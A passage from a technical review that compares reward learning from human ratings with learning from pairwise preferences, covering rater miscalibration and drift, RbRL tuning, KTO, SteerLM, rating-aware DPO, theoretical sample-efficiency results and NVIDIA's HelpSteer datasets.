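All raters share the thresholds θⱼ. For each rater r, bᵣ measures how strict they are, and aᵣ measures how sharply they distinguish between clips. A rater who clicks almost at random gets an aᵣ near zero, so their labels have little influence on the reward model. A separate aᵣ for each rater is more useful than a single noise constant, such as RbRL's k. This model cannot represent a rater who differs from the others only in the middle of the scale, but a model with separate thresholds for each rater can.

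Losses based on order can avoid calibration altogether. If R4 drew all the trajectories for a comparison from the same rater, only the order within that person's ratings would matter. The number of usable pairs would then depend on how the ratings are spread across raters. About half of all possible pairs come from the same rater when two people rate 50 clips each, but only 9% do when ten people rate ten clips each. Wang and Shah prove that scores can hold usable information beyond each rater's order even when the miscalibration is arbitrary, so ignoring comparisons between raters may discard some of that information.

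Researchers could compare these remedies on the human ratings from the R4 study, which are not normalised. Clearer instructions can also reduce differences between raters before training begins, as they did for HelpSteer2. For example, Kharyal and colleagues told participants on Reacher that staying near the target was better than reaching it several times, which was better than reaching it once and leaving.

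### Standards that drift

A rater's own standards can change too. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 90 workers rated the same hundred clips twice. The average rating changed noticeably for 74 of them, rising for 48 and falling for 26. After correction for multiple tests, the change was significant for 27 of the 45 workers who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who chose between "good" and "bad". Part of that difference probably arises because a small shift is easier to detect on a finer scale.

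People's feedback can also change because the agent changes. Knox and Stone suspected this, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found it in the experiments behind COACH, reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Yu and colleagues' robot did not improve, yet most workers' ratings still changed, more often upwards than downwards. Ratings can therefore drift for at least two reasons, which can push them in opposite directions.

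Drift makes the labels contradict each other. Suppose a rater calls any clip with a quality above 40 "good" in the first five minutes but requires 70 later. An early clip of quality 45 is then "good", while a later clip of quality 60 is "neutral". Every loss that combines the two ratings will push the reward model to prefer the worse clip. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment from 2011 in which an agent used positive and negative feedback directly as its reward. The agent learned useful policies from consistent feedback but worse ones when the feedback changed over time.

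R4's changeable rating classes help when a rater signals a new standard, for example by adding a class. They don't help when "good" gradually changes meaning, because the program still treats the old and new labels as equal. One could treat each part of a session as a separate rater with its own thresholds, or compare only clips from the same part.

Liu and colleagues try to prevent drift through the interface. When a teacher scores a new trajectory, the program shows the most relevant trajectories the teacher has already scored as reference points. Teachers can also revise their old scores. The references give ratings some of the consistency of comparisons, but looking at them takes extra time.

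Yu and colleagues instead correct the scores afterwards. Their method, STEADY, assumes that a person's scores come from separate distributions for positive and negative feedback. It reconstructs the two distributions, labels each score as positive or negative, and weights it using the person's rating statistics. On a robot reaching task with ratings from non-experts, models trained this way did better than those trained on binary feedback or on the raw scores.

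### Tuning RbRL

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much more reliable RbRL could become with better settings. They suspected that uneven classes were the reason RbRL sometimes did worse with more classes. Using simulated ratings on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, they varied eight settings. Five were ordinary choices for any neural network: the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of layers, the activation function and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The other three were the teacher's class boundaries, the constant k and the formula for the class probabilities.

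Changing the teacher's boundaries simulates raters with different standards. With two classes, the strictest teacher called a clip "good" if its true return was above 15, and the most lenient one required only 7.5. On Cheetah, RbRL did best with a boundary of 12.5, so its success depends partly on how strict the rater is.

The new formula makes each class's probability depend on the distance between R and the midpoint of the class:

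Qᵢ = exp(−k(R − mᵢ)²) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − mⱼ)²)

When the classes are equally wide, this formula is identical to the original, because the two exponents differ only by a constant that cancels. When the widths are unequal, the new formula no longer favours wide classes, but the most probable class may not be the one whose interval contains R. If the boundaries are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, a clip with R = 0.4 lies in the "good" interval but is closer to the midpoint of "neutral" than to the midpoint of "good". Rose and colleagues found the new formula more stable when the teacher's standards changed, but neither formula was consistently better across the three tasks.

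They tried values of k from 0.1 to 10 and recommend about 1, though the results on Walker with six classes hardly differed, ranging from 912 to 931. A low k prevents the model from giving any label a high probability, but training still raises the predicted rewards of good clips and lowers those of bad ones. This is because, when k is very small, the derivative of the loss is roughly 2k times the difference between the average midpoint of all the classes and the midpoint of the clip's own class. The normalisation then fixes the scale.

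Rose and colleagues report that changing the activation function improved the return on Cheetah with two classes by over 100%, from 130 to almost 300. But in the same paper's test of k, RbRL scored between 372 and 481 on that task with two classes. The large percentage therefore seems to come more from an unusually low baseline than from an unusually good activation function.

The evidence for dropout is also weaker than it looks. At least one of the five dropout rates beat no dropout in 11 of 12 comparisons, but if all six settings were equally good, this would happen by chance in about 10 of the 12.

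The final version combines k = 1, the AdamW optimiser, two hidden layers, 5% dropout, the arctangent activation function and a learning rate of 0.0005. With two classes, it did better than the original settings on all three tasks, and on Walker its results varied less with the number of classes. Rose and colleagues chose these settings using the same three tasks, so the gains on a new task may be smaller. They describe the study as work in progress and have not yet tested the settings with human raters.

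## Training the policy directly from ratings

In the methods described so far, ratings affect the policy only through a reward model. They can also be used to train the policy directly, because a clip rated "very bad" is already an example of what the agent should avoid.

### Pushing away from low-rated behaviour

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, keep the RbRL reward model of White and colleagues and add a second term to the policy's objective. They treat every rating class except the highest as a kind of failure. For each of these classes, they fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve over several quantities at once) to the states and actions in its clips. They fit another to the current policy's behaviour and measure the difference between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions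 and grows as they separate. The stated aim amounts to maximising

E[R̂(σ)] + Σᵢ ωᵢ KL(Dᵢ ‖ D_π), for i from 0 to n − 2

where Dᵢ is the Gaussian for class i and D_π is the one for the policy. The weights ωᵢ are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, starting from the worst class. With four classes, "very bad" clips therefore push twice as hard as "bad" ones and four times as hard as "good" ones, while "very good" clips affect only the reward model.

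Suppose forward speed is the only quantity, with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The KL divergence is then half the squared difference between the average speeds, and each class pushes the policy's average speed away from its own with a force of ωᵢ times that difference. Suppose also that the "very bad", "bad" and "good" clips have average speeds of 0, 1 and 3, and the policy's is 2. The two lower classes push it up by 2 and 0.5, and the "good" class pushes it down by 0.25, so the policy speeds up. At a speed of 6, the total push has grown from 2.25 to 9.25, although the robot is far from all the low-rated behaviour. It would make more sense for the push to fade with distance.

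The printed formulas don't quite match this aim. Wu and colleagues subtract the divergence in an update that increases the objective, which would draw the policy towards the bad clips. Their formula for the divergence also has the wrong sign on the distance between the averages. The two errors cancel for the averages but not for the spreads, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check the signs in the code.

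Wu and colleagues tested the method on the same six control tasks used in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, with three to six classes and ten runs per setting. The table shows each method's best average return across the four class counts, and the gain over RbRL at each count.

| Task | RbRL, best | With policy term, best | Gain with 3, 4, 5 and 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 403 | 429 | 16%, 4%, 23%, 24% |
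| Ball-in-cup | 829 | 874 | 21%, 9%, 13%, 5% |
| Finger-spin | 560 | 646 | −2%, 13%, 14%, 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 239 | 337 | 60%, 41%, 45%, 29% |
| Walker | 798 | 825 | 14%, 22%, 4%, 3% |
| Quadruped | 454 | 477 | −8%, 55%, (226%), 53% |

The gain of 226% probably comes from a copying error. The score behind it, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the one for Walker with four classes, so the table leaves it out of Quadruped's best score. The new method scores higher in 21 of the other 23 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the extra term did nothing. But only two of the individual gains (Finger-spin with six classes and HalfCheetah with five) reach p < 0.05, going by the printed standard errors. The gains are also smaller if the experimenter can choose the number of classes for each method, between 3% and 15% on every task except HalfCheetah.

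It is also unclear whether the different levels of failure matter. Wu and colleagues did not test equal weights for all the lower classes, and pushing the agent away from any earlier behaviour might help by making it explore. They leave the choice of weights open. In describing the experiments, they don't say whether people or a program gave the ratings.

### Asking for a rating

A language model can learn from ratings by taking them as part of its input, as in SteerLM (Dong et al., 2023). As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers first train a model to predict people's ratings and use it to label a large set of answers. They then fine-tune a language model to produce each answer given the prompt and its labels, for example "helpfulness: 4". To get a good answer from the trained model, they put the highest rating in the input.

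This keeps all the classes and needs no boundaries or distances between them. But it doesn't use their order, because the labels are only pieces of text. If we swapped the labels 1 and 3 throughout, the model could fit the data just as well.

A perfectly trained model of this kind follows Bayes' rule:

P(answer given rating) ∝ P(answer) × P(rating given answer)

Suppose 20% of the answers to a prompt are careful and 80% are sloppy, and raters give the top label to 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the sloppy ones. When conditioned on the top label, the model gives a careful answer with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, while a policy trained to maximise reward could give a careful answer every time.

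Asking the model for the top label also favours risky answers. Suppose one kind of answer is always rated "neutral", and another is rated "bad" 60% of the time and "good" 40% of the time. A model asked for "good" will never choose the first kind, however much worse "bad" is than "neutral", because only the chance of a "good" rating matters.

The model may not produce an answer with the rating it was asked for, and Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* that the original SteerLM method does not enforce this. Their revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers and trains the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. This again requires a reward model, to estimate how likely each answer is to have the requested rating. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its variant of SteerLM drifted so far from the starting model that its answers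 had a very large perplexity, meaning that they had become highly improbable.

### Desirable and undesirable answers

Other methods treat the policy itself as a reward model. If a policy maximises a reward r minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, then

r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer, and Z is a number that makes the policy's probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z cancels because the two answers being compared share a prompt. With a rating of a single answer, Z stays in the loss and is usually too hard to compute, so methods that use single answers have to handle it another way.

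Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace it with a reference point z₀, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Each answer has one of two labels, "desirable" or "undesirable". With h = log(π / π_ref), the loss is

- λ_D (1 − logistic(β(h − z₀))) for a desirable answer
- λ_U (1 − logistic(β(z₀ − h))) for an undesirable one

If β is 0.1, z₀ is 5, h is 20 and both λs are 1, the loss is 0.18 for a desirable answer and 0.82 for an undesirable one. The λs correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D to between 10 and 15 times λ_U.

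KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses. The logistic term in its loss is RbRL's two-class probability, with h as the predicted return, z₀ as the class boundary and β as the constant k. With both λs at 1, the loss is half the absolute error that Luu and colleagues used to handle noisy labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback, that the policy may ignore difficult examples that it needs.

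When they replaced the loss with cross-entropy, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on school mathematics problems and from 52.6% to 43.2% on difficult reasoning tasks. In their main comparison, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. However, most of the labels came from comparisons, with the preferred answer marked "desirable" and the other "undesirable", so the results don't show how well KTO works with ratings split into two classes.

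### Where to cut the scale

For ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing a cut point and giving more weight to answers rated further from it. The table shows how this works on a scale from 0 to 4, with the cut either between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. Each number is the first push, in units of β/4, that KTO gives an answer when training starts from the reference model. In the weighted columns, an answer's weight is the distance between its rating and the cut.

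| Rating | Cut at 1.5 | Cut at 2.5 | Cut at 1.5, weighted | Cut at 2.5, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

Training makes an answer rated 2 more likely with the lower cut, exactly as if it were perfect, and less likely with the higher cut, exactly as if it were useless. Weighting reduces this difference, but it again assumes distances between classes that the ratings don't contain.

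The choice of cut can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy A always gives answers rated 2, while policy B gives answers rated 0 half the time and 4 the other half. With the lower cut, all of A's answers are desirable and half of B's are, so A ranks higher. With the higher cut, none of A's answers are desirable but half of B's still are, so B ranks higher. Regression on the original numbers would rate the two policies equally.

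Cutting the scale into two groups also discards information about order. If each of the five classes contains ten answers, the ratings determine which answer is better in 1,000 pairs. Either cut in the table preserves the order of 600 of those pairs, and a cut between 3 and 4 preserves only 400.

Another option is to leave out the middle of the scale. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) scores each answer with several automatic evaluators. It labels an answer desirable if its lowest score is at least 7 and undesirable if its highest is at most 4, provided that the scores also agree closely enough. This leaves few borderline answers to mislabel, but it keeps only 3.45% of the answers. The desirable answers average 9.23 and the undesirable ones 2.42, but KTO doesn't use the size of that gap.

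### Keeping more than two levels

The simplest way to keep every level is to regress the policy on the ratings. *UNA* (Wang, Bi et al., 2024) sets Z to 1 and minimises the squared difference between β log(π / π_ref) and a normalised score. The zero point of the scores then matters, because a policy can't make every possible answer more likely than it was under π_ref. If all the rated answers have positive targets, their extra probability has to come from unrated answers.

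Researchers trained each of four language models on HelpSteer2 twice, once with the human scores and once with only "desirable" and "undesirable" labels. Training with the scores gave better results in 23 of 28 comparisons. Average accuracy was 56.4% with the scores and 49.0% with the labels on a test of truthfulness, and 38.9% and 28.8% on a test of following instructions. On difficult mathematics, however, three of the four models did worse with the scores.

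These gains may overstate the value of the extra levels, since the runs with scores used a learning rate six times higher. The binary labels also came from comparing the two answers to each prompt, so a "rejected" answer could have a higher rating than a "chosen" answer to another prompt. A fairer test would create the binary labels by splitting the same scores at a fixed threshold. The binary version used cross-entropy and beat KTO in 15 of the 28 comparisons, so cross-entropy isn't always the worse choice for two classes.

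*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) computes Z exactly by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. If there are no ties, the quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and Z is β(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 1, an answer better than 90% of the reference answers should become 1.43 times as likely, and one better than only 10% should become 0.64 times as likely. Quantiles suit an ordinal scale because they depend only on order. But the method needs scores for several answers to each prompt. A scale with only a few rating classes would also produce many ties, so Z would have to be a sum over the classes.

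Ratings can also be added to DPO. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the difference between two answers' ratings inside the loss, much like margin Bradley-Terry. They tested this method on three models and two benchmarks, using ratings from GPT-4, and it did best in three of the six cases. Swapping the ratings in up to 30% of the pairs hardly changed the results as long as the multiple was small. However, the loss uses only the difference, so it treats ratings of 4 and 3 the same as ratings of 1 and 0. Viano and colleagues argue that a model should imitate both answers if both are good and avoid both if both are bad, but they leave a loss that can do this to future work.

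### Unrated behaviour

A direct loss computed on a fixed set of ratings gives no guidance about answers outside that set. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are good 30% of the time, bad 30% of the time, and of an unrated kind 40% of the time. If training removes the bad answers and keeps the ratio of the other two the same, the share of good answers rises to 43% and that of unrated ones to 57%. Viano and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO and similar methods made even the preferred answers less likely and favoured answers unlike those in the data.

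A reward model can score those new answers. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), training on newly generated answers beat training on a fixed set for both objectives and both model sizes tested. But in that experiment, the judge that scored the new answers also defined the correct preferences, so the reward had no errors for the policy to exploit. A reward model learned from a few hundred ratings does have errors, and a policy that generates new behaviour can find them.

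The multi-level method for robots combines these two risks. Its policy term pushes the agent away from most of the behaviour that people have rated, so its reward model then has to score behaviour for which it has the least data. Collecting new ratings during training would reduce this risk, but the published algorithm collects all its ratings before it uses the policy term.

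## Ratings compared with pairwise preferences

Learning a reward from people requires choosing which judgement to ask for and which loss to fit to the answers. Most experiments change both at once. For example, R4 earned more reward than the preference methods on most of its simulated tasks, but it used both different labels and a different loss, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

The choice between collecting ratings and collecting pairwise preferences is largely independent of the choice of training loss. If a person rates one answer 4 and another 2, an experimenter can train the reward model to predict the two numbers by regression, or treat the first answer as preferred and use the Bradley-Terry loss.

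### Twenty people, half an hour per method

White and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise preferences in a study of 20 people who had no experience with the simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a robot called Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, with the two tasks in random order. With only two classes, RbRL's loss is close to the Bradley-Terry loss, so the two methods differed mainly in the kind of judgement people made.

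People gave 14.0 ratings a minute on average but only 8.7 preferences. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

Ratings led to about the same returns as preferences on Cheetah and did somewhat better on Swimmer, where the agent also learned quickly at the start. When one of the researchers gave the labels, ratings did better on both tasks, with a single run each. The backflip has no built-in reward, so the team compared videos of the best policies. Both methods learned a backflip, and the team thought the one learned from ratings looked more like a proper one.

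In a questionnaire, participants described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and they felt they had done the task better with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The evidence on speed and workload is stronger than the evidence on returns. Each average return comes from seven people with one training run per method, so differences between people can't be separated from random variation between runs. Because one Cheetah run with ratings failed badly, White and colleagues also plotted the top three participants, for whom ratings beat preferences throughout. But choosing participants by their results can create such a gap. The best three of seven results typically average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if the team picked them separately for each method, the method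 with more variable results would look better even if the two were equally good on average.

The study also used only two classes, so a rating could carry no more information than a comparison. It therefore did not test one of the main arguments for ratings, that using several classes gives the learner more information per label.

### Why equal numbers of queries are not equal effort

Experiments with simulated teachers usually give each method the same number of labels. A program answers both rating and pairwise queries instantly, but people take time to answer. The table uses the average speeds from the user study to compare different ways of giving the methods equal budgets.

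| Equal budget | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries | 71 minutes, 1,000 clips | 115 minutes, 2,000 clips |
| 1,000 clips shown | 71 minutes, 1,000 queries | 57 minutes, 500 queries |
| 60 minutes | 842 queries, 842 clips | 522 queries, 1,044 clips |

Comparisons took 61% more of people's time than ratings for the same number of queries. They took less time for the same number of clips, because people spent 4.3 seconds on each clip they rated and 3.4 on each clip they compared. Giving both methods the same amount of time is fairest if people's time is the main constraint.

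Ratings and comparisons that take the same time can provide different amounts of information, because ratings are less informative when most clips are bad. If 10% of the clips are good, a two-class rating provides 0.47 bits, or 6.6 bits a minute at the speed in the study. Comparisons can provide up to 8.7 bits a minute if the program picks pairs whose order is hard to predict. Two-class ratings therefore provide less information per minute than the best comparisons when fewer than about 15% of the clips are good, which is common early in training. However, people also tend to be slowest at comparing the pairs that are hardest to predict.

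Most of the effort in judging a language model's answers is reading. In a recent NVIDIA dataset, described below, the conversation before an answer averages 2,638 characters and the answer averages 1,695. Rating one answer therefore means reading about 4,300 characters, and comparing two means reading about 6,000, or 39% more. If different people rate the two answers, they read about 8,700 characters in total. If the same person rates both, she reads the conversation only once and can see the answers side by side.

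### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

The main argument for comparisons is that people don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, cite three studies that found people choose fairly accurately among a small number of items. A direct test would have the same people both rate and compare the same items.

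In the data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same annotators scored two answers to a prompt and then compared them on a scale from −3 to 3. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. Three to five people judged each pair.

The raw preferences were not especially reliable, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, well below the 0.706 for the helpfulness ratings before filtering. Wang and colleagues then filtered out disagreements as they had for the ratings, which raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878.

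They point out that this is higher than the final 0.791 for helpfulness. But the last step removed the pairs that people found hardest to order, and the ratings had no such step. The filter was also stricter for preferences, because it allowed a difference of 2 points on both scales, which is a third of the preference scale but half of the rating scale.

Low agreement on raw preferences doesn't prove that comparing is harder than rating, though. Two answers to the same prompt are often similar, which leaves few real differences to agree on. Ratings also vary with the prompt, since some prompts are easier to answer well than others.

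Comparisons separate some answers that ratings leave tied. The two answers had the same helpfulness score in 26.8% of pairs, and annotators still consistently preferred one in nearly half of those, or about 12% of all pairs. But another 7.4% of all pairs had different scores and no overall preference. Overall, ratings ordered 73% of the pairs and preferences ordered 78%.

That is a small advantage for comparisons, but the test probably understates it. The annotators saw both answers while rating, so they could use each as a reference point for the other, which someone rating one clip at a time can't do.

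The "neither is valid" option also partly addresses White and colleagues' complaint that annotators can't use a comparison to say "A is better, but both are bad". However, Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither is valid" judgements from the training data, so the reward model did not learn from them.

### What theory says about biased ratings

Ji and colleagues compare the two kinds of feedback in a contextual bandit, a decision problem with only one step. The policy is given a state, picks an action and receives a reward, much as a language model is given a prompt and produces an answer. The learner has a fixed dataset of ratings or comparisons. They measure a policy by its shortfall, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best action.

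In their model, an action with true reward r gets the rating

rating = h(r, ε)

where ε is random noise. The average rating, written h̄(r), always rises with r, so raters put actions in the right order on average. But they can stretch or shrink the distances. In the paper's example, rewards run from 0 to 1 and h̄(r) = r². This describes a harsh rater who gives an action worth 0.5 an average rating of 0.25 and one worth 0.1 an average rating of only 0.01.

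Such a rater makes it hard to tell poor actions apart. If two actions have true rewards of 0 and 0.1, their average ratings differ by 0.01. With the same noise, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes 100 times as many ratings as detecting a gap of 0.1. Ji and colleagues prove that with this kind of bias, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as one over the fourth root of the number of ratings. If people's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model on the true reward, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings or four times as many comparisons.

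This result is less damaging to ratings than it sounds. In the paper's example, the noise shrinks along with the average rating, so a policy that picked the action with the highest average rating would avoid the slowdown. The slowdown comes from the algorithm, which subtracts the same penalty from all actions sampled equally often and sets any negative result to zero, so low-rated actions all end up with the same value. The guarantee for comparisons also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs and rewards up to 1, and ignoring the other constants, the bound only falls below the largest possible shortfall after about 50 billion comparisons. The bound is probably very loose, but it can't show that comparisons do better than ratings on a dataset of realistic size.

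Another of their theorems concerns data that cover some actions only rarely. One extreme rating can then make a rarely tried action look excellent, causing a shortfall that persists however large the dataset is. The theorem requires noise with no upper limit. It does not apply to the scales used for RbRL or HelpSteer2, because their three or five classes limit how high a rating can be.

Both results assume that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues also analyse what happens when people compare actions by the same distorted standard, h̄(r), that they use for ratings. For two actions whose biased rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

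ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a rating. By this formula, ratings need fewer samples whenever σ² is 4 or less. A direct calculation with bell-curve noise puts the break-even point closer to σ² = 1. Even that is a standard deviation as large as the whole scale, so the advantage of comparisons disappears either way.

But this comparison favors ratings, because the Bradley-Terry model makes the pairwise preferences extremely noisy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a person prefers the best possible action to the worst only 73% of the time.

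For a fairer comparison, suppose both kinds of judgement have the same source of error. A rater perceives each clip's quality with a normally distributed error, then either rates the clip on a fine scale or says which of two clips seems better. To tell two similar clips apart with the confidence that four fine ratings give, she needs about 3.1 comparisons. If she can only rate clips "good" or "bad", she needs at least 6.3 ratings, even when the boundary between the classes lies exactly between the two clips. At the speeds in White and colleagues' study, the fine ratings would take 17 seconds, the comparisons 22 and the two-class ratings 27, although a finer scale would probably slow people down. Neither kind of judgement has a large inherent advantage, so which works better depends mostly on how many classes people can use consistently and how much their standards drift.

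Ji and colleagues conclude that human preferences probably contain less bias than ratings, on the grounds that preference methods work better in practice. However, preferences did not work better in the user study above, and the evidence from language models below doesn't clearly favour them either.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of a given clip, scores for groups of similar states and actions ("descriptions"), and comparisons between such groups. They used ten simulated tasks: six with walking, running or swimming, three with driving, and one with a robot arm. A program produced 10,000 labels for each kind of feedback from the true reward or from expert policies.

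Metz and colleagues trained the reward models on ratings using squared error and on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss. The ratings ran from 1 to 10, with evenly spaced class boundaries, and the comparisons left out pairs with very similar returns.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally did best, except on Swimmer, where demonstrations did. When the program added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. But a higher correlation didn't reliably lead to a better policy, which fits R4's odd result on cheetah-run.

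Metz and colleagues argue that these results challenge the assumption that comparisons are better. The results show that a learner can do well without comparisons, but not which kind of judgement suits people better. The ratings and comparisons came from the same returns, so neither had the shifting standards that make people's ratings unreliable. The loss also changed with the type of label. Descriptions have an unfair advantage because each one gives the average true reward of a small group of states and actions, which no person could report so precisely. There were 10,000 labels of each kind, but at the speeds in the user study, people would need 12 hours to give the ratings and 19 to give the comparisons.

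### The same answers with two kinds of label

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise preferences for language models, using the same prompts and answers. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness ratings, on preferences, or on ratings and then preferences.

| Labels | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
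| Preferences | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on preferences differ by 0.3 points, a gap that chance can easily produce with 2,985 test pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The 1.2-point gap between the two Bradley-Terry losses supports this, because the ordinary version ignores the strength of each preference.

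Using both kinds of label gave the best result, but it was only 0.7 points better than using ratings alone. White and colleagues had suggested a similar sequence for robots, with ratings first to give a quick overall picture and then comparisons to refine it. For the language model, the second stage helped only with the scaled loss.

Wang and colleagues removed near-ties and disagreements, which left 7,118 pairs of answers for the preference models, compared with 10,681 in the rating dataset, so the data were not perfectly matched. Discarding near-ties is a disadvantage of training on comparisons this way, whereas regression can learn from two answers with the same score.

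Fitting a Bradley-Terry loss to preferences made from the ratings would have shown whether the labels or the loss mattered more. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found the results "comparatively lackluster", but they give no figures. They suspect that the conversion misses preferences between answers with the same score. This may be part of the reason, but it is unlikely to explain much, because the ratings order nearly as many pairs as the preferences do.

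Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 smaller models (0.5 to 10 billion parameters) and got a very different result. Regression beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by a wide margin on most of them. The table shows the range of results on RewardBench.

| Model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 84.3 | 60.9 | 23.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.9 | 56.8 | 22.1 |
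| Gemma 2, 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemma, 2B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |

They write that the gap is much smaller for stronger models and name Gemma 2 9B as an example. But its gap of 15.8 points is the largest among the six Google models they tested.

Differences this large are probably due more to the training than to the two kinds of label. The Bradley-Terry models trained for one epoch on the preference data in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models trained for two epochs on a larger dataset, or more than 600 updates. RewardBench's Chat category contains easy pairs, and the Llama 3 model got 93.9% of them right with regression but only 73.2% with Bradley-Terry, where guessing would give 50%, so the Bradley-Terry version looks undertrained. The 70-billion-parameter model did well with a similar training recipe, perhaps because a stronger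 model needs fewer updates.

The loss also did not account for how strong each preference was, which lowered the larger model's performance by more than a point. The regression models relied partly on preference data, which was used to set the weights of their five scores. The study is a good reason to try regression when training a small reward model on limited data, but it is weak evidence that collecting ratings is better than collecting preferences.

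### What developers collect now

NVIDIA's public datasets have moved from ratings to comparisons. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which annotators made graded comparisons and wrote a short reason for each. It contains 40,476 pairs, labelled by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. The researchers trained their main reward models with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss.

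Ahrabian and colleagues also say that Bradley-Terry is the most popular choice for reward modelling and that regression is less explored. Developers can automatically check verifiable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, but still need human judgements for tasks like writing a story.

Graded comparisons share some of the difficulties of rating scales. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company often said that an answer was "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often gave weak or conflicting preferences. Wang and colleagues think that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that answers to the multilingual prompts differed less in quality. If training is the reason, the meaning of "slightly better" is no more fixed than that of "neutral", although people may still agree on which answer is better.

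They also consider RewardBench out of date, because the best models score above 95% and some of its pairs contain clues unrelated to quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a RewardBench score of 94.1 for a slightly modified version of the best reward model in the table, but that modified model scored only 70.7% on the harder RM-Bench. Both matched comparisons of regression and Bradley-Terry used only RewardBench, so their rankings might not hold on harder tests.

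Some newer reward models write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The best of these trained on the comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for the best Bradley-Terry model. Averaging 32 critiques raised the result to 85.5%. Even one critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score, so using these models to train a policy takes a lot of computation.
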